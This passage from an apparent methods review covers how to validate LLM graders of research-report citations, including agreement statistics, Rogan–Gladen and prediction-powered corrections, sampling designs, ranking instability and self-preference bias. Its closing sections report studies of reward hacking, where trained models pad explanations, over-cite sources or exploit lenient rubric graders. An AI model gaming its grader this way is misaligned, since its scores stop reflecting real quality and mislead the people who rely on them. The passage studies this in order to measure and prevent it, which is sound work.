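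The annotators also seem not to have spotted the same faults. They made only 32 rejections, spread over 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one of the five annotators objected. Shi and colleagues report an agreement of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic where 1 is perfect, but that mainly reflects how often everyone approved. The more common kappa statistic, calculated from the same counts, would be below 0.1, which is close to chance.

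In *DeepFact*, experts working unaided judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. After the audits, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues showed the same experts these claims, explained how they had made them, and asked whether the answers were right. The experts confirmed 99.3%. This is good evidence that the answers were sound, because the experts could see exactly what had changed in each sentence. It also shows that confirming a given answer is much easier than working it out unaided.

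Zhan and colleagues' check of DeepHalluBench, where the annotators had probably seen the grader's output, has a similar weakness.

### Two blind labels and a third opinion

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) used a more demanding design. The benchmark tests whether reports cover the important facts about a topic. For example, one item is whether a report on "roguelike" video games states that the 1980 game *Rogue* inspired the later game *Hack*. Ten PhD-level annotators helped check the graders, using 3,695 such items from 12 reports.

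Two people labeled each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing each other's labels or the grader's. When they disagreed, a third person reread the relevant passages and decided. Agreement between the first two people was high, with a kappa of 0.84.

The narrow wording of the items probably helped the annotators agree. They used written criteria for each label, which specified, for instance, that merely mentioning a related game does not count. The answer was also always in the report. Checking a citation requires reading a second document and judging what follows from it, so a panel using the same design might agree less often on whether a source supports a claim.

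Huang, Yan and colleagues then compared three graders with the final labels. These are the average F1 scores, first with all three verdicts and then with "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied":

| Grader | Three verdicts | Two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

Merging the verdicts raised every score, much as Sharma and colleagues had found. It also changed the graders' ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from last with three verdicts to second with two, so many of its errors came from confusing partial coverage with none. An evaluator who chooses a grader this way should use the same verdicts in the test as in the final scoring.

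As in RuVerBench, any mistake that both annotators made remained in the final labels. The panel also covered only 12 reports, while the full evaluation scored 2,304, so those 12 may not include the kinds of writing that are hardest for the grader.

In a separate check of whole reports, three experts rated six reports for each of 12 questions, scoring breadth, depth and overall quality from 1 to 10. They did not know which agent had written a report, what score it had received or how the other experts had rated it. The researchers averaged the three experts' ratings and compared the averages with the benchmark's scores. The average rank correlation for overall quality was 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a score that only counted the facts covered.

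The paper does not report how closely the three experts agreed. Ratings of 3, 6 and 9 have the same average as three ratings of 6, but only in the second case do the experts agree. Publishing the individual ratings would let readers see how much the experts differed.

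## What a small sample of human labels can show

A human panel usually labels only a small share of the claim–citation pairs that a grader scores. Evaluators can use those labels and a few standard formulas to correct the grader's overall score and calculate the uncertainty of the corrected score.

In a made-up example, a grader judges 1,000 pairs and passes 800 of them. The evaluators draw 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails at random, and people label all 200 without seeing the grader's verdicts. They find 12 false passes and 30 false fails.

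### Correcting the support rate

The grader's own support rate is 80%. According to the labels, 88% of its passes and 30% of its fails are supported, so the corrected support rate is

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 76.4%

The same formula works when the labeled pairs are a random sample of all pairs. For that case, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that none of the standard corrections is more precise than this formula in large samples.

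The uncertainty comes from having labeled only 100 pairs of each kind:

Standard error = √(0.8² × 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 100 + 0.2² × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) = 2.8 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 82%. If the evaluators drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The grader's uncorrected 80% lies inside this interval, so 200 labels are too few to show that its overall score is wrong. The margin doesn't account for mistakes by the panel.

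### Two ways to count false passes

Scaled up to all 1,000 pairs, the labels give these estimates:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 704 | 96 | 800 |
| Grader fails | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 764 | 236 | 1,000 |

The 96 false passes are 12% of the claims the grader passed. Readers need this figure to decide how far to trust a passed claim. The false pass rate is the share of unsupported claims that the grader passes. Here it is 96 of 236, or 41%, so the grader misses about two in every five unsupported claims. This rate is much less certain than the support rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54%.

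Using raw counts can easily give evaluators the wrong false pass rate. The 200 labeled pairs include 82 unsupported claims, of which the grader passed 12, or 15%. That figure is far too low because pairs the grader failed make up half of the sample but only a fifth of all pairs. To correct for this, each labeled pair the grader passed has to count for eight pairs, and each one it failed for two.

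### Five agreement statistics

The same estimates can produce very different measures of agreement:

- **Percent agreement** is the share of pairs on which the grader and the people give the same verdict. Here it is (704 + 140) ÷ 1,000, or 84%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is what would result if both sides gave verdicts at random but kept their overall pass rates. Here it is 0.8 × 0.764 + 0.2 × 0.236, or 66%, so kappa is 0.54.
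- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). It estimates chance from both sides' verdicts pooled together, and it also works with several raters, missing labels or ordered scales. Here it is 0.54.
- **Gwet's AC1** uses the same formula as kappa but, for two verdicts, sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two sides' pass rates. Here π is 78.2% and chance agreement is 34%, so AC1 is 0.76.
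- **F1** is 2 × correct passes ÷ (all the grader's passes + all supported claims). Here it is 1,408 ÷ 1,564, or 0.90. It gives no credit for correct fails. Calculated for unsupported claims instead, it is 0.64.

The statistics diverge further when nearly all claims are supported. This table shows three made-up graders, each tested on 1,000 pairs:

| Grader | Supported claims | False passes | False fails | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | F1 |
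|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A | 940 | 6 of 60 | 94 of 940 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| B | 940 | 50 of 60 | 50 of 940 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| C, which passes everything | 940 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 940 | 94% | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Grader B and the people each pass 94% of the pairs, and they agree on 90%. By kappa's definition, they would agree on 89% by chance, so 90% is barely better than chance. AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as verdicts become more one-sided. Here it is only 11%, so by AC1 the same 90% is far better than chance.

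Grader A's results show why some researchers prefer AC1. Its error rates are the same in both tests, yet its kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.47 only because supported claims are more common in the second. But A and B have almost the same AC1 on the second set, although B misses five-sixths of the unsupported claims, and the grader with the highest AC1 catches none. For checking citations, a low kappa is therefore a useful warning, but the two error rates, with the counts behind them, are more informative than any of these statistics. Shi and colleagues reported an AC1 of 0.95 for the DualGraph panel, whose verdicts were similarly one-sided.

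F1 has the same weakness in real tests. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.908 for relevance and 0.710 for factual support, but its kappa was almost the same for both. Much of the difference in F1 arose because 79% of the sources were relevant and only 18% supported their claims. A program that called every source relevant would have had an F1 of 0.88, higher than the F1 of six of the eight graders.

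Percent agreement also depends on how evenly the verdicts are split. In early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply the same yes-or-no criteria to research reports (*Autorubric*, 2026). The two graders agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. The example with 84% agreement had nearly the same kappa because its verdicts were less evenly split, so more agreement was expected by chance.

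### Why high agreement does not make correction unnecessary

Researchers often report high agreement between an LLM grader and people, then analyze the grader's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, comparing groups that did not differ with tests that should find a difference only 5% of the time. With biased graders, uncorrected scores produced far more false findings. On rating scales, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the tests still produced a false finding about 37% of the time.

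Agreement statistics show how often the grader errs, but not whether its errors favor one group. A grader with little random error can agree closely with people and still have a small, steady bias. Because the random error is so small, the bias looks like a real difference between the groups.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A grader's passes are a mixture of supported claims that it rightly passes and unsupported claims that it misses:

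Pass rate = support rate × (1 − false fail rate) + (1 − support rate) × false pass rate

Solving for the support rate gives

Support rate = (pass rate − false pass rate) ÷ (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

In the example, the false pass rate is 40.7% and the false fail rate is 60 ÷ 764, or 7.9%. The corrected support rate is (0.80 − 0.407) ÷ (1 − 0.407 − 0.079), or 76.4% again. The raw counts from the 200 labels would have given a false pass rate of 15%, a false fail rate of 25%, and a corrected support rate of 109%.

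Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their version assumes that the grader's two error rates are the same in the labeled pairs as in the pairs being scored. The share of supported claims may differ between the two sets, so evaluators can in principle reuse old labels for new reports.

The correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. In the example, the denominator is 0.51, which roughly doubles the errors. Having few labels of one kind also makes the correction unstable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended items that are not in the catalog, tried the correction on the film collection MovieLens with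 only three labeled examples of nonexistent films. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

It can even be less precise than ignoring the grader and averaging the human labels. Under Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, a grader whose two error rates are equal improves on human labels alone only if both rates are below about 15%, however many items it grades. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

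### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't need the two error rates. It measures how far the grader's pass rate differs from the people's support rate in the labeled sample and subtracts the difference:

Support rate = overall pass rate − (pass rate in the sample − people's support rate in the sample)

In the example, false passes are 9.6% of all pairs and false fails are 6.0%. The grader therefore overstates support by 3.6 points, and subtracting that difference from 80% gives 76.4%. This correction assumes that the labeled pairs are a random sample of the pairs being scored, or that the evaluators have weighted them to match.

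A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

Support rate = people's support rate in the sample + λ × (overall pass rate − pass rate in the sample)

The formula doesn't use the grader's verdicts when λ is 0, and it is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best λ is the share of passed claims that are supported minus the share of failed claims that are supported. In the example that is 0.88 − 0.30, or 0.58.

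Suppose the evaluators had instead drawn 200 pairs at random, and people found 78% of them supported while the grader passed 83%. The grader passes only 80% of all pairs, so the sample probably contains slightly too many supported claims. PPI++ therefore lowers the 78% human estimate by 0.58 × 3 points, to 76.3%. Ordinary PPI lowers it by the full 3 points, to 75%.

A random sample of 200 would typically give these 95% margins if the grader's error rates were the same as in the example. For these margins, the 1,000 pairs count as a sample of the agent's wider work.

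| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.5 |
| PPI | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 |

PPI++ does best, ordinary PPI does slightly better than the human labels alone, and Rogan–Gladen does worse than the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge which of two models' answers people had preferred, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Uncorrected scores were worse than either, and for some combinations of grader and models, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

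PPI can correct a bias that evaluators don't know about. Arawjo built an artificial example in which a grader was biased toward long answers, and a new set of writing rules made answers better but shorter. The grader's scores barely differed between the old and new versions (−0.08 points out of 25), although they agreed well with people's scores. With 15 human labels per version, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5.

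### When the labels come from other reports

PPI can give a badly wrong estimate if the labeled pairs come from reports with a different support rate. Suppose the evaluators in the example reuse labels from older reports, where only half of the claims were supported, and the grader's error rates have not changed. In the old reports, the grader would pass 66% of claims, overstating support by 16 points. Subtracting 16 points from 80% gives 64%, but the true figure is 76%. The verdict-by-verdict formula gives 58%, which is even further off. Rogan–Gladen still gives 76%, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

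But a grader's error rates often do change. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 3% of unsupported claims in one of the tests described earlier and 64% of wrong-page citations in another. The rates can also differ between agents within the same test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. These are the differences that each method estimated, with positive numbers favoring Gemma:

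| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grader | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The grader was little better than guessing on Gemma's answers but considerably better on Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models made a wrong result more extreme, and the interval still excluded the true value. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated the gap, and its interval also narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ or the grader is poor.

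Researchers often cannot check whether a grader's error rates on one set of data hold on another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments that a language model had sorted into similar and different. The labels used to measure the model's errors included no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the correction depends on the assumption that the model was equally accurate on those pairs. The safest choice for a citation score is to label a new random sample from each agent's reports.

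### How many labels a grader can save

A grader's value for PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. If people label *n* of *N* pairs, their labels are worth

Effective number of labels = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n* ÷ *N*))

In the example, ρ² is 0.30, so 200 human labels combined with the grader's scores are about as informative as 263 human labels alone. Despite 84% agreement, the grader increases the effective number of human labels by only about a third.

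Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, or a kappa of roughly 0.6 for yes-or-no verdicts. If ρ² is below 0.2, the grader isn't worth using for this purpose. Arawjo also suggests at least 30 human labels for each agent or condition, because PPI can perform poorly with very few labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated in advance how many human labels a grader can save. With a ρ² of 0.7 and 2,000 graded items, 65 human labels give the same precision as 200 labels without a grader. Grading more items has diminishing returns, because the number of human labels needed cannot fall below 1 − ρ² times the number needed without a grader. That minimum is 60 labels for Kim's grader and 140 for the grader in the example.

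### Choosing which pairs to label

The evaluators in the example labeled equal numbers of pairs that the grader had passed and failed. This gives enough of both, which matters most when one verdict is rare. If a grader fails only 2% of pairs, a random sample of 200 will contain about four fails.

An even split also finds more of the grader's mistakes for the same number of labels. It found 42 in the example, while a sample in proportion to the verdicts, with 160 passes and 40 fails, would find about 31. But the proportional sample would find about 19 false passes instead of 12, because it includes more passes, and it would narrow the margin on the support rate from 5.4 to 4.9 points. Evaluators who want to revise a rubric that rejects good citations may prefer the even split, while those who mainly want to publish a support rate should sample more of the passes.

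Graders that give a score instead of a verdict allow finer groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 systems that had each answered 1,000 questions with cited evidence. People had already labeled every answer as supported or not, so the researchers could make an estimate using only 250 labels per system and compare it with the result from all 1,000. The scores came from AutoAIS, an automatic checker from 2022.

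The simplest method worked well. It sorted the answers into ten groups by score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. Sampling without the groups typically made the squared error about twice as large. Getting the same reduction by labeling more answers at random would have taken about 400 labels instead of 250. Once the answers were grouped by score, even the best possible linear correction using the scores reduced the squared error by only 1.5% to 5.3%.

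The researchers also tried giving more labels to the groups where the scores suggested more uncertainty. This reduced squared error for 13 of the 19 systems and increased it for the other six, with changes ranging from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, AutoAIS scored the answers in its top group as almost certainly supported, so the method cut that group's share from 25 labels to five, although people had found only 77% of those answers supported. A method that allocates labels by a grader's confidence will therefore assign the fewest to groups where the grader is confident but wrong.

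Evaluators can use a first batch of labels to choose which items to label next, but the ordinary formulas may then give intervals that are too narrow. When Liu, Zou and colleagues did this, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that most PPI methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier labels do not influence which items people label next.

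### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose a panel checks 20 randomly chosen unsupported claims and finds that the grader correctly failed all of them. Its false pass rate could still be as high as 14%, because a grader that misses 14% of unsupported claims has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

To bring this upper limit down to 5%, the panel would need 59 unsupported claims with no false passes among them. If 23.6% of claims are unsupported, as in the example, it would have to label about 250 random pairs to find that many. If only 5% are unsupported, it would have to label about 1,180. Labeling only the claims the grader failed would not help, because none of them can be false passes.

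Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts. At the example's rate, a sample of that size would include only about 12 to 24 unsupported claims. Even if the grader passed none of 12 unsupported claims, its false pass rate could still be as high as 22%.

PPI is also misleading when the grader agrees with every human label in a small sample, because the interval is then calculated as if the grader made no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented pairs to the labels for each condition, one false pass and one false fail, and disclosing the addition. The added pairs leave the estimated bias at zero but widen the interval.

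### Claims from the same report

The formulas so far treat every label as independent, but claims in one report often share sources and mistakes. If an agent misreads a key article, ten claims may fail together. This matters when evaluators want to draw conclusions about an agent's work in general from a few of its reports. A standard adjustment is

Effective number of labels = labels ÷ (1 + (labels per report − 1) × correlation within reports)

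Suppose a panel labels 20 pairs from each of 10 reports, and the correlation between labels within a report is 0.1. The 200 labels give only about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the margin of error for human labels alone grows from ±5.9 to ±10 points. With two pairs from each of 100 reports, the 200 labels would be equivalent to 182 independent ones. If each label takes the same effort, it is therefore better to label a few claims in each of many reports.

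The grader's verdicts cluster in the same way, so grading more claims from the same few reports does not make up for having few reports. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounted for clustering by resampling whole papers. It drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result with all the comments on those papers. It did this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results.

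Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade chemistry students' answers, with and without five worked examples. The examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions, correcting 54 errors and introducing 32 new ones. If the decisions were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But they came from only about 120 student answers, each graded on several criteria, so Rao and Callison-Burch reported the gain without running a significance test.

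### Keeping tuning and test labels apart

As with DeepHalluBench, evaluators who use human labels to improve a grader need different labels to measure its errors. Arawjo applies this even to informal changes, such as reading a few disagreements and rewording the prompt. If evaluators used the same labels for both, PPI would underestimate the grader's errors and correct too little.

Even choosing between prompts can make a grader look more accurate than it is. Suppose evaluators test ten prompts, each right 84% of the time, on 50 labeled pairs. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will appear to be right about 92% of the time. Different prompts for the same model tend to make many of the same errors, so the real exaggeration would usually be smaller. The evaluators can avoid it by setting aside a random part of the labels before looking at any, and using that part only once,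 to test the finished grader.

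## What grader errors do when scores are used to rank or train agents

An evaluator who only wants to publish an agent's support rate can correct the grader's errors with a sample of human labels. When scores are used to rank agents, the number of errors matters less than whether the grader makes them equally often for every agent. Training is riskier, because an agent rewarded by a grader learns to produce the kinds of unsupported claims that the grader passes.

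### When errors shrink a gap and when they reverse it

Suppose sources support 80% of agent A's claims and 70% of agent B's. For both agents, the grader wrongly fails 10% of supported claims and wrongly passes 30% of unsupported ones. The measured support rates are

A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

B: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%

If a grader has the same error rates on two agents, the measured gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate). When this factor is 0.6, a 10-point lead shrinks to 6 points. The ranking stays the same as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, but evaluators need about 2.8 times as many claims to detect the 6-point gap with the same confidence.

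Now suppose A often cites journal articles that the grader can only partly read, which raises the grader's false fail rate to 20% for A alone. A's measured support rate drops to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70%, and B ranks first. Grading more claims would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong order.

Because most claims are supported, a false fail rate only 7.5 points higher for A than for B would erase A's lead, while B's false pass rate would have to be 20 points higher than A's to have the same effect.

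### Three research systems and two graders

Rao and Callison-Burch compared research agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Its 931 yes-or-no criteria concern what a report covers, not whether its citations support it. In early 2026, two graders scored the same reports by the weighted share of criteria they met:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
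|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 11.8 points |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 15.1 points |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 3.9 points |

Both graders ranked the agents in the same order, but Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Sonnet as the grader (p = 0.003) and not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). An evaluator using only one of them would have reported either a clear winner or no detectable difference, depending on the grader. The results are still consistent, since each grader's 95% interval for the lead includes the other's estimate.

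The graders' scores differ more for Grok. Gemini 3 Flash gave all three agents higher scores than Sonnet did, but the increase was much smaller for Grok than for OpenAI. As a result, OpenAI led Grok by 15 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader and by 4 points with Sonnet. Nobody independently judged the disputed criteria, so it is unclear which grader was more accurate. ResearcherBench's original evaluation, which used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader, put OpenAI narrowly ahead of the Gemini agent.

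The order was much less stable on individual questions. The two graders ranked all three agents the same way on only 15 of the 65 questions (23%), compared with about 17% expected by chance.

### Ten agents and two graders

Newer graders agreed well with each other on a larger set of agents. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten agents on Chinese financial research tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna each checked whether the agents' reports contained the analyses that experts usually include, such as a comparison with named competitors. The two graders agreed on 85% of these checks (kappa 0.71).

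GPT-6-luna's scores were 8 points lower on average, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.87. This means the graders disagreed on the order of only three of the 45 possible pairs of the ten agents. They agreed on the order of all 28 pairs that DeepSeek scored more than two points apart.

Many of the gaps were smaller than that. Claude Opus 5.5 came first under both graders, but its lead over GLM-5.3 was only 2.0 points with one and 1.0 with the other, too small to rule out a tie. Relative to GPT-6-luna, the DeepSeek grader tended to favor agents that wrote longer reports, which is another difference between graders that varies by agent.

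The graders agreed far less when looking for flaws in the arguments than when checking completeness. Under a rule about whether sources were suitable for the claims made, DeepSeek flagged 341 answers and GPT-6-luna flagged 25, with only eight in common. The two graders' rankings under this rule were unrelated (tau −0.04). For factual and citation accuracy, tau was only 0.18, so the graders ordered about 18 of the 45 pairs differently. Neither grader had web access, and DeepSeek used a lower reasoning setting for these rules than for the completeness checks. Still, a stable ranking on completeness is weak evidence that a ranking on citations would be stable too.

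The choice of requirements also affected the ranking. When Wang, Wang and colleagues kept only the requirements found in one randomly chosen expert report per type of task, a different agent came first in 24% of the draws.

### Do graders favor their own model family?

A grader that is more lenient toward its own model family can reverse a ranking because its error rate differs between the models it compares. Evidence of this bias in source checks is limited and mixed. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, found that its graders scored their own models' answers 3.23% higher on average. Its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses two graders to reduce this bias. But in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the graders o3-mini-high and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash most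 faithful, while Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second.

Other tasks give stronger evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. With the correct verdicts known, the researchers could measure how often a grader wrongly passed its own model's work compared with work from unrelated families. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated families. It was 97% accurate overall, so the ratio is based on few errors. When the criteria concerned simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 graders showed a statistically significant preference for their own work.

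The coding result may come from shared mistakes rather than favoritism. A model that misinterprets a problem when it writes the code may make the same mistake when it grades the code. Similarly, a grader could misread a table just as an agent from the same model family did, and mark the resulting claim as supported.

If so, hiding the agent's name will not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a November 2026 study of medical answers, found that doing so removed only about 8% of the bias. In a study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias more, but some remained.

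A grader's preference for its own model family does not always change a ranking. In *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B both favored their own families but ranked 19 models in much the same order. *RubricAtlas* used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as both grader and contestant and found no clear self-preference after allowing for report length. However, its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a bonus of up to two points, enough to move DeepSeek several places in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close.

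### How training exploits a grader

Grader errors can change which of several reports gets the highest score, and REFLECT's graders were worse at picking the best of several reports than at comparing pairs. Training repeats this choice thousands of times. In a common method, the agent writes several reports on the same question, the grader scores them, and the training software makes the agent more likely to write like those that scored above average. If a report scored well because of a false pass, the agent learns to write like that report too. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises in this way while the quality it should measure falls.

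A false pass rate measured before training can be far too low afterwards. Suppose one in ten of an agent's unsupported claims cites a page that is on the right topic but does not contain the claim. The grader passes 80% of these claims and 5% of the other unsupported claims, so its overall false pass rate is 12.5%. If training teaches the agent to cite such pages for all its unsupported claims, the rate rises to 80%, although the grader has not changed.

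False fails also push the agent toward unsupported claims. If the grader passes only 60% of supported claims that combine facts from several pages, the agent gets more reward from unsupported claims that pass 80% of the time. It may also learn to copy single sentences from its sources.

### An experiment with an exact answer

Researchers usually cannot measure this effect exactly, because they can compare a grader only with another grader or a few people. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by training a small model to explain decisions made by access-control rules. These rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A program can compute which features determined a decision and use them to score the reasons the model cites. Research agents cite web pages instead of features, but they too can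 cite only the right sources or cite everything.

With the exact score as its reward, the model improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new rules. The researchers then used a lenient grader that checked whether the cited features were sufficient to explain the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough.

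A second lenient grader, which measured recall without precision, had the same effect. The score it gave ended at 0.974, while the true score ended at 0.692. An agent trained on citation recall alone could likewise learn to attach every page it found to every claim.

Lenient graders did more damage than strict ones for the same amount of error, but this may not hold elsewhere. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school math problems in which random false fails did more harm than random false passes. Random errors are harder to exploit because the model cannot learn which wrong answers will pass.

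### Training against a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a training grader's scores drift from those of stronger graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of grading criteria. In some runs the reward came from GPT-4o-mini, and in others from the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the reference graders and were not used in training.

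Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to pass, and calculated the share that all three reference graders rejected:

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts and 20% of its scientific ones were incorrect passes. The figures in the table are not directly comparable with these, because they cover only newly passed criteria. They could also rise without any exploitation, because as real improvement slows, a larger share of the new passes will come from verdicts that flip at random.

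Two other results make exploitation the more likely explanation. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the scores it gave kept rising while the reference graders' scores leveled off. The model trained with it also peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving on that benchmark at the end of training.

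The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The graders passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer didn't state, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the exact point. All three can occur in citation checks. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger grader makes fewer errors of the same kinds.

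Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a stopping signal that does not need reference graders. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the signal is how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. It reached its best value within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference graders' scores. The method can limit the damage, but it does not identify the criteria the grader wrongly passed.

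Even an accurate grader could not make up for gaps in the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the reference graders preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they scored 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only 9% was for correctness or things to avoid.

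### A different grader for the final test

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent based on Qwen3-8B with a reward that depended partly on its citations. The training grader, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, checked each claim against its source. Its instructions could produce false passes because they count a claim as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it. The sentence about the Bergen nurses could earn full marks with the right year, city and nap length but the wrong result. The instructions also describe fully supported text as almost identical to the source, which could reward copying.

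Sentences that need no citation also get full marks. If six of an agent's ten claims have full support and the other four have none, its average score is 60%. Adding ten sentences of recap would raise it to 80%. This average made up 12% of the total reward, which limits how much an agent could gain by adding such sentences.

As a safeguard, the researchers tested the agent on benchmarks with graders from other model families. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, citation precision rose from 84% to 92% after reinforcement learning, and citation recall rose from 61% to 72%. The agent had therefore learned more than the quirks of one Qwen model. But graders from different families can share weaknesses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was too lenient in Hwang and colleagues' study.

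Rao and Callison-Burch ran a similar check after training a small model with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. The model's score rose by 3.9 points when Gemini 3 Flash graded it but by only 2.3 points when GPT-5.4-mini did, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. GPT-5.4-mini scored newly written answers, so the difference does not prove that the model had exploited Gemini 3 Flash.

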